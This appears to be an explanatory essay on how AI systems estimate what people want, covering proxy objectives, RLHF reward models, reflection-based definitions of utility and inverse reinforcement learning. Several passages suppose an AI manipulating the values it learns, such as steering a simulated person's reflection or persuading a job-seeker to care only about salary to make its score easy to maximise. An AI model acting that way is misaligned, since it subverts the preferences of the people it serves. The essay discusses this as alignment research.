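# Estimating What Stakeholders Want: Simplified Representations and True Objectives

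## What is being estimated, and what makes a representation simplified?

Computer systems that make or recommend decisions work from a simplified model of what somebody wants. Suppose a person asks a software assistant to find them a job. The assistant gives each offer one point for every $1,000 of salary and subtracts one for every five minutes of commuting. An offer at $60,000 with a 20-minute commute scores 56, an offer at $55,000 with a 40-minute commute scores 47, and the assistant recommends the first. The job-seeker also cares about having friends at work and doing work that feels worthwhile, but neither affects the score. Economists, statisticians, philosophers and AI researchers have asked whether such a score can count as an estimate of what the person really wants and, if so, how a system should act on it.

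The job-seeker is the *stakeholder*, the person, group or institution whose goals the system should serve. The *true objective* is what the score stands for, which here is everything that makes one job better than another for this person. Whether exactly one such thing exists is disputed. The points formula is a *representation*, an explicit model of the stakeholder's goals that a system can compute with. It becomes a *proxy* once the assistant searches for the job with the highest score, because the assistant is then optimising the formula instead of the true objective. The software that uses the formula to pick jobs is the *downstream system*. A different company may have built it, and it receives only the numbers, so its input includes the score of 56 but no indication that the formula omits friendships.

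The formula is also a simple *utility function*, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. Doubling every score and then adding ten would not change any recommendations. Decision theorists normally treat a utility function as unique only up to such changes, as the philosopher Sven Neth notes in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026).

A *reward function* is the numerical score that engineers program or train a learning system to maximise. It usually assigns points at each step, and the value of a whole course of events is the sum of those points. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that this makes some goals awkward to express. If the job-seeker promised their present employer months ago to stay until a project ends, whether it is good to resign on Monday depends on that promise. A step-by-step reward can reflect the promise only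 if the description of Monday includes a record of it. A utility function over whole histories avoids the problem but is harder to infer from what people do.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard utility functions as "at best, approximate" representations of human preferences, but explain why people still use them. A list of all of someone's preferences between possible futures would be impossibly long, and it would be little help in evaluating a job that was not on it. A utility function is compact and scores any new job offer.

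### Three ways to simplify

Neth describes the state of the world as a list of *n* features. The true utility function depends on all of them, and the proxy depends on a smaller number, *k*. Neth calls this a *subset proxy*. In the job search, *n* is at least four (salary, commute, friendships, meaning) and *k* is two. Features are usually left out because they are hard to measure. A job advert can list the salary but not whether the new colleagues will become friends. Judging health by a daily step count is the same kind of simplification.

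A proxy can also keep every feature and use a simpler formula. In Neth's example, the true utility is αx + βy, where α and β are the weights on each feature. Someone who doesn't know the weights might use x + y. Suppose the job-seeker cared only about pay and commuting, but every five minutes of travel should have subtracted three points instead of one. One offer pays $60,000 with a 40-minute commute, and another pays $55,000 with a 20-minute commute. The assistant's formula gives scores of 52 and 51, so it recommends the better-paid job. The correct weights give 36 and 43, which reverses the recommendation, even though the assistant's formula includes everything the job-seeker cares about.

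A proxy can also use a different feature that tends to move together with the one that matters. An assistant that cannot measure how pleasant a workplace is might use staff turnover. In a traffic control example from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), the average speed of cars stands in for commute time, since higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The paper defines this correlation relative to a base policy, meaning some existing way of behaving, which here is typical human driving. The correlation may not hold once a controller starts to direct the cars in ways that human drivers never would.

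One score can simplify in all three ways at once, as the job score does if the assistant also estimates commuting time from distance on a map. The three are still worth distinguishing because they need different fixes. Asking the person more questions about pay and travel might improve the weights, but it won't add friendships to the formula. A substitute feature, such as distance for commuting time, needs to be checked again whenever circumstances change.

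### Learning a score from comparisons

A system can learn the formula from examples of what people prefer, so nobody has to write it by hand. This is attractive where there is no correct answer to check against. Lambert illustrates this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot. A reader can probably say which is better, but would struggle to score either one consistently out of a hundred from day to day.

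*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) presented an influential version of the method. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward, as a video game supplies points. In this version, a human overseer compared pairs of short segments of the system's behaviour and said which they preferred. Developers of language models adopted the approach under the name *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. First, paid annotators compare pairs of answers from the language model. A second model, the *reward model*, then learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score highly.

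The link between scores and choices is nearly always the *Bradley–Terry model*. It supposes that each option has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of somebody choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the rewards are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance of choosing A. If A's reward is higher by 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the chance is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%. The reward difference equals the log-odds of choosing A, which is the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves these chances unchanged, so the data can determine the differences between rewards but not their absolute level.

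Training infers rewards from people's choices. The reward model starts with more or less arbitrary scores. For each comparison in the data, the training program uses the current scores to calculate the probability of the choice the person made, then sets a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of that probability. If the model scored the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, the penalty is about 0.31. If it scored the chosen answer 1 point below, the penalty is about 1.31. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the total penalty, and repeats this over the whole dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression (the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome) on reward differences.

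The model can be tested because it requires log-odds to add up. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each reward difference is 1, so the difference between A and C must be 2 and people should choose A over C 88% of the time. If they choose A over C only 60% of the time, no set of rewards fits all three percentages.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two sources of reward now used for language models in addition to comparisons. One is automatic checking, mostly in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution. The other is a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that another language model assesses one by one before the results are combined into a single number. Even when a machine can verify the answer, someone still has to decide what earns points and how many.

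### Sampling error, the wrong estimand and the missing target

A learned score can miss its target because there are too few data. Suppose the true chance that a job-seeker chooses one offer over another is 73%. After 100 comparisons, the observed share will typically be off by about 4 percentage points, and after 10,000 by less than half a point. This is *sampling error*, and it shrinks as data accumulate. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), how quickly it shrinks depends on how clearly people prefer one option in a pair to the other and how well the comparisons connect the options. If the job-seeker compares Boston offers only with Boston offers and Chicago offers only with Chicago offers, the scores of one city's offers relative to the other's are not *identifiable*, meaning that no amount of such data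 would determine them.

Even with unlimited data, a method can fail in another way, because its *estimand*, the quantity it converges to as data accumulate, may not be the quantity anyone wanted. *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), an article for sociologists, instead uses the word for the target of an analysis. It distinguishes a theoretical estimand, which the researcher states without reference to any statistical model, from an empirical estimand, which data can inform. For the job-seeker, the theoretical estimand might be how good each job would be for them. The empirical one might be how often they pick it over others after reading the adverts, and linking it to the theoretical one requires an assumption.

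For the statistical half of this problem, Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting the model recovers the true choice probabilities if choices follow the Bradley–Terry pattern. They also prove that if choices do not follow it, the fit settles on the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, where "closest" gives most weight to the pairs that come up most often. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives a small example of how this approximation can be harmful, and the example translates easily into job offers.

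Suppose that on careful reflection the job-seeker would rank offer A first, B second and C third. A's strengths are its people and its purpose, which hardly show in an advert, so A beats each of the others only 60% of the time. B's advantage over C is pay, which is easy to see, so B beats C 88% of the time. The better offer wins most of the comparisons in every pair. But with 100 comparisons of each pair, A collects 60 + 60 = 120 wins and B collects 40 + 88 = 128. When all pairs come up equally often, Bradley–Terry scores follow total wins, so the fit ranks B first. Collecting more comparisons in the same way would make the estimates more precise but would not correct the ranking. Xing attributes the error to the model treating a choice that is hard because the options are close in the same way as a choice that is hard because the difference is hidden.

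Xing also looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, a pattern that no single set of scores can reproduce, compared with the 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The misfit is probably real but small, since the best single set of scores loses only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. It also doesn't show that inattention is the cause because, as Xing says, the votes pool many voters and many kinds of question, and pooling can produce cycles by itself.

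Developers of RLHF saw the broader problem early. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns against testing a model with the same people who labelled its training data. Success would show that the model had fitted their judgements, but not whether those judgements "capture what we really care about".

Both of these failures presuppose a target, but sometimes there may be no single quantity to estimate. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write that the standard method assumes that each annotator has a preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that combining annotators recovers a common signal. They think this is reasonable when one answer is plainly better. It is much less reasonable for, say, a routine greeting, where annotators must give a rating even though they may have no preference. There may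 also be no single target if the job-seeker neither prefers one of two very different offers nor finds them equally good, or is moving with a partner who wants something else. Even in these cases, the fitting procedure returns a score for every option.

These possibilities are hardest to tell apart when choices split evenly. If the job-seeker picks each of two offers half the time, the offers may be nearly equal in value, one may be much better in a way the adverts conceal, or the job-seeker may have no view and be answering because the assistant asked. Bradley–Terry gives the two offers equal scores in all three cases, and more answers of the same kind would confirm the 50% split without showing which case holds. Ghafouri and colleagues propose asking the same question again on another day or with different wording, since a genuine preference should stay the same. That helps to identify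 answers that don't reflect a preference, though someone who values the two offers almost equally might well change their answer too.

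## Is a person's true objective something a calculation could find?

Anyone who calls the job assistant's score an estimate is making three claims. The first is that there is a fact about how good each offer would be for the job-seeker. The second is that some procedure, if carried out, would return that fact. The third is that the available evidence, such as the job-seeker's answers and past choices, bears on what the procedure would return.

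Some of these claims can be true when others are false. Julius Caesar had a definite number of hairs on his head when he died, and someone could have counted them then, but we cannot determine the total from surviving evidence. Conversely, fitting scores to choices produces a number for every offer, even when there may be no fact for that number to match. Several proposals define a person's objective precisely enough to calculate with, and they differ in which of the three claims they establish and which they assume.

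### Utility from preferences between gambles

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic derivation of a utility function in 1944. Their theorem concerns preferences between gambles, such as a 50% chance of job A and a 50% chance of job C. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
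- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

If a person's preferences satisfy all four conditions, there is a utility function *u* such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Any other function whose expected value ranks gambles the same way has the form *au* + *b*, with *a* greater than zero, so the preferences determine everything about *u* except its scale and zero point.

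Suppose the job-seeker ranks A above B and B above C. To calculate B's utility, an interviewer gives A 100 points and C none, then asks what chance of getting A, with C as the alternative, would be exactly as good as getting B for certain. If the answer is 70%, B's utility is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. Starting with 30 points for A and 10 for C would give B a utility of 24. On both scales, B lies 70% of the way from C to A.

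The calculation finds something here only because the job-seeker already had the preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this kind of utility with the older idea of utility as an amount of pleasure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern treat preference as basic and construct the function to reflect it. If the job-seeker prefers A only because they haven't heard that the company is about to close, the theorem still yields a valid utility function for that mistaken preference. If they have no idea what chance of A would match B, their preferences violate completeness and the theorem yields no function, although there are weaker theories for such people. The theorem thus assumes a determinate answer and supplies a procedure for putting numbers on it. The interviewer has to trust that replies about gambles reflect preferences the job-seeker really has.

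Some decision theorists conclude from results of this kind that nobody needs to write down a utility function, because anyone whose preferences obey the axioms is already maximising one. Neth replies that this gives very little guidance. An assistant that always picked the job with the longest commute would obey the axioms, and in Neth's starker example, so could an AI system that killed everyone. Also requiring the system to learn our preferences doesn't help much. Under the theorem's assumptions, that is the same task as learning our utility function, so it is no easier than building a good proxy.

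### Utility as the result of reflection

A person's present preferences can rest on mistakes, so another approach looks to the preferences they would have under better conditions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this *indirect normativity*. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance as whatever a rational agent would value in idealised conditions, instead of writing them down.

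The AI researcher Paul Christiano turned the idea into an explicit definition. According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a critical essay, the designer first makes a mathematical model of one person's brain, then specifies a simulated environment in which that person can spend centuries thinking about what is good. The utility function is whatever the person eventually comes up with, and it is defined even if nobody runs the simulation. The essay compares it to the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but infeasible to count. Mathematicians can still estimate that number very well, and Christiano hopes that a capable AI could estimate the result of the person's reflection in a similar way.

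Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, also by Christiano, defines a world's utility to a person as how good that person would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. The AI doesn't know this number, so it acts on the expected value. Suppose the job assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the job-seeker, after long reflection, would rate offer A at 80, and a 40% chance that they would rate it at 20. A's expected rating is 56. If the assistant is sure that B would get 60, it recommends B. Ordinary evidence can change these estimates, even though nobody will ever observe the reflection. For example, if the assistant learns that the job-seeker bitterly regretted an earlier job like B, it should lower B's expected rating.

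Christiano also considers applying the definition to actions instead of whole worlds. This might be easier, because a world is an enormous thing to judge and the reflection would then need to be only as wise as the AI it guides. The AI could not choose an action for the sake of a good consequence it could not foresee.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) claims that the proposal was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He does not present it as an adequate solution to controlling AI.

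In the online discussion, one participant worried that the AI might influence the very output it was trying to estimate. The simulated person would presumably want to know how an AI would use their answer, and might try to predict its behaviour or run a copy of it. Their answer could then depend on how the AI makes decisions, so an AI that wants a high score would have reason to decide in whatever way leads the person to define a score that is easy to maximise. The participant thought this might count against indirect normativity in general. Another replied that the simulation could take no input from outside and the people in it could refuse to simulate the AI, so the AI would have nothing to influence. But those people might drop this precaution once they thought they understood the theory well enough.

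A system that learns what to value can have a similar incentive without any simulation. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) identifies when certain agents have reason to steer which values they acquire, and describes an "indifferent" agent that has no such reason. A job assistant that writes its own questions and is judged by the formula it ends up with would benefit from persuading the job-seeker to care only about salary.

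*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises an objection that I think is harder to answer, since it would apply even to an AI with no influence over the result. The designer has to choose whose brain to model, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long. The designer also has to decide whether to include hunger. People think worse and are less generous when they are hungry, but the capacity to suffer may be part of what makes them care about others. If a model of the job-seeker at 25 values adventure and a model at 45 values security, the definition gives a determinate answer for each but no reason to prefer either.

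One possible reply is that people who reflected for long enough would converge, whatever their starting point. The essay treats this as a serious possibility, but not one certain enough to stake the future on. So the proposal establishes that there is an answer and a procedure that would produce it, but not that the answer is the job-seeker's own objective.

Christiano later revised the definition to rely on people very similar to those who will actually exist, each of whom can delegate the judgement to a future person. Christiano was concerned that an AI might be unable to reason about the original, very abstract definition, and that people in the strange circumstances it described might reach bad conclusions. Christiano acknowledges that the newer version has its own problem. Someone late in the chain may realise that an earlier decision was a mistake but keep quiet, because the AI would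 respond to the complaint by bringing about a different future in which that person never exists.

### Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong's research programme stays closer to the preferences people already have. Its basic unit is the *partial preference*, a comparison in a person's mental model between situations that differ in one respect, such as a short commute and a long one. Each partial preference is weighted by how strongly the person holds it. Armstrong looks for partial preferences in mental models because many combinations of preferences and mistakes could produce the same behaviour.

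The method collects partial preferences by asking hypothetical questions that are too short to change a person's opinions. It groups similar preferences, extends them to situations the person has not considered, and combines them into one utility function. People also have *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about their preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, and these change the weights of lower-level preferences. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises the order of work as sorting the preferences into levels, starting from the top, and updating the procedure after finishing each level.

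Armstrong illustrates all this with an imaginary robot that takes objects from a conveyor belt and sorts them into bins. "Rubes" are red cubes and "bleggs" are blue eggs. Sloppy training has left the robot with these partial preferences:

| Partial preference | Weight for rubes | Weight for bleggs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| Correct bin over floor | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 9 |
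| Floor over conveyor belt | 2 | no preference |

The robot also dislikes seeing either object move one step along the belt towards the exit, with a weight of 1.

The weights for rubes don't add up. Going from the wrong bin to the floor is worth 12 and going from the floor to the correct bin is worth another 12, which makes 24, but the direct comparison between the bins gives 20. The method looks for the utilities that fit all three as closely as possible. For each preference it takes the difference between the weight and the gap in utility, squares it and multiplies by the weight. If the floor has utility 0, the correct bin *a* and the wrong bin −*a*, the total misfit is

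20(20 − 2*a*)² + 12(12 − *a*)² + 12(12 − *a*)²

This is smallest when *a* is about 10.46, a compromise between the 10 that the direct comparison implies and the 12 that the other two imply. The same calculation for bleggs gives 8.60.

*toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* explains why Armstrong gave up a simpler method, which turned each preference into a utility function and added the functions up. In the post's example, that method gave two outcomes the same utility even though the only direct comparison between them favoured one. It also counted some preferences twice. If someone preferred A to B and B to C, adding a preference for A over C widened the gap between A and C, even though the first two preferences already implied the third. When all three preferences have weight 1, the newer formula puts A above C by 4/3, which is between the 2 implied by the separate steps and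 the 1 implied by the direct comparison.

The calculation then applies the robot's meta-preferences. One, with a weight of 1, is to treat rubes and bleggs alike, so each weight in the first three rows moves one point towards its counterpart. The 20 and 17 become 19 and 18, and the formula now gives about 9.84 for rubes and 9.22 for bleggs. The other, with a weight of 2, is that only preferences involving bins should matter. The preferences about the belt have weights of only 2 and 1, so this removes them.

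Research on the robot could in principle reveal the weights in the table, but other parts of the result come from rules that Armstrong chose. Some of these rules hardly affect the result. For example, if the formula did not multiply each squared difference by the weight, rubes would start at 10.67 instead of 10.46.

The rule for options that the robot has never compared makes more difference. The robot has no preference between a blegg on the belt and a blegg on the floor, so the method treats them as separate groups and gives each group an average score of zero. As a result, a blegg at the start of the belt scores +2 and a blegg that falls off the end scores −2. Armstrong calls these values odd, since the common-sense scores would run from 0 down to −4. A reader of *toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* asked for the intuition behind the rule and was told that no information distinguishes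 the groups.

The same rule would apply to a job-seeker who had never compared a Boston offer with a Chicago one. Suppose each city has one good offer and one bad one, 2 points apart. Each city's average must be zero, so both good offers score 1 and both bad ones score −1. Then nine more Boston offers arrive, all almost identical to the good one. To keep Boston's average at zero, its ten good offers must drop to about 0.18, and the good Chicago offer, still at 1, now beats them all. The discussion of *categorial preferences and utility functions*, a post responding to Armstrong, identified the weakness that near-copies of an option can raise or lower a whole group's scores.

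Rules about meta-preferences can also change what the robot does. Before meta-preferences take effect, the belt scores range from +2 to −4.44. A meta-preference with a weight of only 2 still removes them all, because in Armstrong's method it acts on the weights of the underlying preferences and not on the final scores. Suppose strange objects start to arrive that might or might not count as rubes, and the robot can press a button to stop them. With the belt scores in place, a cautious robot might press it, since it loses 4.44 points if a rube leaves the room. Without them it has no reason to, because ignoring the objects doesn't lower its score.

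The method must also handle things that don't fit its categories. If a purple cube arrives, the robot could ignore it, treat it as partly a rube, or use additional bins for objects in between. Armstrong thinks the best choice depends on how machine learning extends the concept, on the designers' defaults and on the robot's meta-preferences. He later worked on this problem more generally. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the example of a system that can recognise hot dogs and then sees a new combination of sausage and bread.

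The difficulty is much greater for people. One critic of the programme values positive conscious experiences but has no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one, so he or she could not extend that preference to every possible world. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not do this, but he thought the difficulty arose earlier, when the method has to work out what a person's concepts refer to.

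Armstrong acknowledges that his method relies on stipulations. He thinks it constructs a utility function, and that it would be dangerous to assume a unique one exists to be discovered. He hopes the details won't matter much, because any reasonable synthesis would avoid disasters. An AI that knew only that people dislike pain might abolish human relationships, which can be painful. But most people also have strong preferences against total loneliness, and a synthesis that included these would rule that out. His hope seems plausible for catastrophes that nearly everyone would recognise. It is less helpful for choosing between two decent job offers, where small changes to the rules could reverse their ranking.

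Another commenter pointed out that once designers have stipulated a procedure and a model of the person, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the result against. An assistant could still be wrong about what Armstrong's method would return for this job-seeker, and more evidence about the job-seeker would help. But that evidence would not show that equal averages were the right rule.

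### Reasons, roles and the case for utility

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong starting point. They criticise a group of assumptions they call *preferentist*: that people roughly act to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that an AI should satisfy the preferences of the person it serves or, if it serves many people, their combined preferences.

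Their main objection to the first is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, which a list of preferences leaves out. Suppose the job-seeker turns down a sales job at $70,000 because the firm cheats its elderly customers, and takes another at $60,000. Philosophers call "cheats" a *thick* concept because it both describes what the firm does and condemns it. An assistant that records only the choice might conclude that the pay was too low and suggest an $80,000 job at the same firm. If it knew the reason, it would avoid other firms that cheat and might reconsider this one if the firm stopped cheating.

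Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. The job-seeker might care about both friendship and money without having any exchange rate between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function can work for narrow tasks where people are willing to settle on a rate. If they are right, many comparisons outside those tasks have no determinate answer. A procedure that returned one would be adding a judgment that the person's values don't contain, and better evidence would not fix this.

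Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead aligning each AI system with standards suited to its role, negotiated by the people with a stake in it. For a job assistant, these might include disclosing any payments from employers, describing the applicant honestly and never resigning on someone's behalf without asking. An advantage of such rules is that people with very different values could agree on them. But an assistant that follows them all still has to decide which of 200 offers to show first. Its role is to find jobs that are good for the person, so it has to work out what that person wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a broad critique and a research agenda, not a decisive argument for any single thesis.

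Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' description of the field has some support. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values to see what the papers took values to be. Most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Ahmed and colleagues also worry that, as developers replace human annotators with synthetic data and language models acting as judges, people will have fewer ways to contest the values built into a system. The review drew on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' critique from the start, so it does not test that critique independently. And even if most researchers equate values with preferences without saying why, they could still be right.

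The best defense of utility models is that they assume much less than their critics suppose. Neth allows the true utility function to be arbitrarily complex and to include fairness and justice. It could give a low score to the sales job because the firm cheats people, and to any course of events in which the assistant lies. It also doesn't need to be a precise quantity in anybody's head. Some of Neth's results require only a ranking of outcomes, which may have gaps, and one requires only that some outcome be best. Role-based norms do not remove the need for trade-offs. An assistant that owes honesty to employers and confidentiality to applicants will sometimes have to choose between them, and a utility function at least makes that choice explicit.

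Neth also describes a drawback of this flexibility. A function broad enough to plausibly measure value is usually too complicated to write down, and one simple enough to use will probably leave out something important. The reply therefore supports the claim that a suitable function exists better than it supports the claim that anyone could find it. For example, a utility function can give a lower value to every firm that cheats its customers, but somebody first has to learn that this was why the job-seeker said no.

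## What can choices and feedback reveal about an objective?

Suppose the job-seeker does have a stable preference between every pair of options. Many people don't, but assuming this lets us ask separately whether an observer with unlimited records of the job-seeker's choices could work out what the job-seeker wants. The observer may not be able to, because very different objectives can lead to exactly the same choices. How much this matters depends on how the observer plans to use the inferred objective.

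### Working backwards from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation, and looks for a reward that would explain it. The policy is usually a person's. Economists separately developed almost the same method, called *dynamic discrete choice*, to study decisions such as when to replace a bus engine. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the learned reward improved route quality by 16–24%.

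The inference needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how someone with a given reward would act. The simplest is that people always take the action with the highest total reward, counting later rewards as well as immediate ones. A more common model allows for noise by setting the log-odds of taking one action over another equal to the difference in their total values. For a single choice between two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Economists usually attribute the noise to reasons the observer can't see, while machine-learning researchers often suppose that people get a small bonus for varying their behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two accounts predict identical choices, so even a perfect fit would not show why the job-seeker's choices vary.

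### Different rewards, same choices

Some of the ambiguity is trivial. As with the points formula, doubling every reward changes nothing for someone who always takes the best option.

A more serious ambiguity arises when choices have consequences over time. Suppose the job-seeker can take job A now or enrol on a course that qualifies them for job B. They enrol, and later take job B. Two reward functions that explain this are:

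| Action | Career reward | Classroom reward |
|---|---|---|
| Take job A now | 50 | 50 |
| Enrol on the course | −10 | 55 |
| Take job B after the course | 70 | 5 |
| Total for enrolling and then taking B | 60 | 60 |

Both rewards give enrolling a total of 60, which beats the 50 for job A. But the career reward suits someone who puts up with a dull course to get a good job, while the classroom reward suits someone who loves the course and hardly cares about the job.

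The classroom reward is a version of the career reward modified by *potential-based shaping*. This method gives each situation a number Φ, called its potential, and changes the reward for every action as follows:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

The discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count, equals 1 in this example. Being qualified has a potential of 65 and every other situation has a potential of zero, so enrolling gains 65 points and taking job B loses 65. Along any path, each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. Only the starting potential remains, and it is the same whatever the person does next.

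Kang sets out a theorem about people who choose with the usual kind of noise. If the observer knows the discount factor and where each action is likely to lead, two rewards produce the same choice probabilities exactly when one is a shaped version of the other. More data of the same kind cannot tell such rewards apart.

According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022), this ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. An assistant advising a similar person about the same course could use either reward, because both recommend enrolling. But suppose the course loses its accreditation and no longer leads to job B. Enrolling is then worth −10 under the career reward and 55 under the classroom reward, so the career reward favours job A while the classroom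 reward still favours the course. The classroom reward is 65 points higher because it assigns the value of becoming qualified to the act of enrolling.

Rawat and Rust describe a similar failure in a simulated four-legged ant that learned to walk from demonstrations. When experimenters disabled two of its legs, an ant trained with a method that does not separate the reward from the potential could not move properly. An ant trained with *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, which is designed to learn the reward and the potential separately, learned a new way to crawl. Kang shows that this separation is guaranteed only under strict conditions. For example, the reward must depend on the situation and not on the action, and the outcome of every action must be certain. Job search doesn't meet the second condition, since an application may or may not lead to an offer.

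An assistant could separate the career reward from the classroom reward by asking the job-seeker whether they would still take the course if it didn't improve their job prospects, or by watching what they do after the course loses its accreditation. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two environments determines the reward up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each.

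### Anchors and predictions that survive

Economists often resolve the ambiguity instead by choosing an *anchor action* in each situation and assuming its reward is known. Suppose an economist studies many similar job-seekers, who can give up the search at any time, and sets the reward for giving up at zero. For simplicity, assume job A is not available.

Among people who have finished the course, 88% take job B and 12% give up. The log-odds are 2, so job B has a reward of 2. The value of being qualified is then log(e² + e⁰), or about 2.13. This is slightly more than 2 because people can still give up when they have private reasons to. Among people who have not taken the course, 73% enrol and 27% give up, so enrolling and everything that follows are together worth 1. Subtracting 2.13 leaves −1.13 for the course itself, so the economist concludes that people dislike it.

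But perhaps giving up after all that work is painful and has a true reward of −2. Job B is then worth 0, being qualified is worth about 0.13, and the course itself is worth 0.87. The percentages are exactly the same, but now people enjoy the course.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit the behaviour that the model can fit. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do when circumstances change. Both claims can be true, but Rawat and Rust's matters more for an assistant that has to give advice in new circumstances. An anchor is most convincing when there is independent evidence for it, as when a bus company knows what a new engine costs.

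We can make some predictions without an anchor. If the government offers a grant worth 10 points to anyone who enrols, the total for enrolling and taking job B rises from 60 to 70 under both the career reward and the classroom reward. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that important classes of prediction are robust to this ambiguity. Predicting the effect of a known payment is much safer than predicting the effect of a change in where the course leads.

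Prediction can also fail when the observer knows the objective but not the beliefs behind the behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work for ordinary patients. Doctors then use it for patients whose blood pressure is held at a particular level by another drug. They construct two causal models that both fit everything observed so far. In one, treatment 1 has an average result of 0.8 and treatment 0 has 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other, treatment 1 has 0.4 and treatment 0 has 0.8. An observer who doesn't know which model the AI uses cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

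The observations still narrow the range of treatment 1's possible advantage from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. Bellot and colleagues also work out when such limits are tight enough to rule out a choice. This is more likely if the new circumstances were already common in the data, and in the example only 40% of ordinary patients had that blood pressure.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

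All of the methods above assume that the observer knows roughly how people turn their preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They model a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns any reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's skills and biases. The observer has to infer both. Even if the observer already knows what the job-seeker would do in every situation, all of these explanations fit perfectly:

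- The job-seeker has reward R and plans rationally to get as much of it as possible.
- The job-seeker has the opposite reward, −R, and plans to get as little of it as possible.
- The job-seeker has no preferences, and their planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.

Asking the job-seeker doesn't help, because their answer is also behaviour. Someone who wanted to avoid job B and always acted against their own wishes would say "I want job B". Watching them in more environments doesn't help either, since they would act against their wishes there too. An assistant that acts on the wrong explanation could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, for any policy the assistant follows, there is a reward consistent with the person's behaviour under which the assistant falls short of the best achievable result by at least half the worst possible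 shortfall.

The reversed and empty explanations seem far-fetched. Scientists usually deal with such hypotheses by preferring simpler ones, and Armstrong and Mindermann examine whether that would work here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program that only outputs that behaviour. The explanation with no preferences is hardly longer than this minimum, since it adds only an instruction to ignore the reward. The reversed explanation adds only two minus signs to the true one, so it is almost exactly as simple.

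The true explanation is probably longer than the minimum, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment, the amount people would pay for goods changed when they thought about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to separate the effect of the digits on each price from the effect of a taste for chocolate. People's judgments about such questions vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of the questions, which suggests that behaviour alone isn't enough to answer them.

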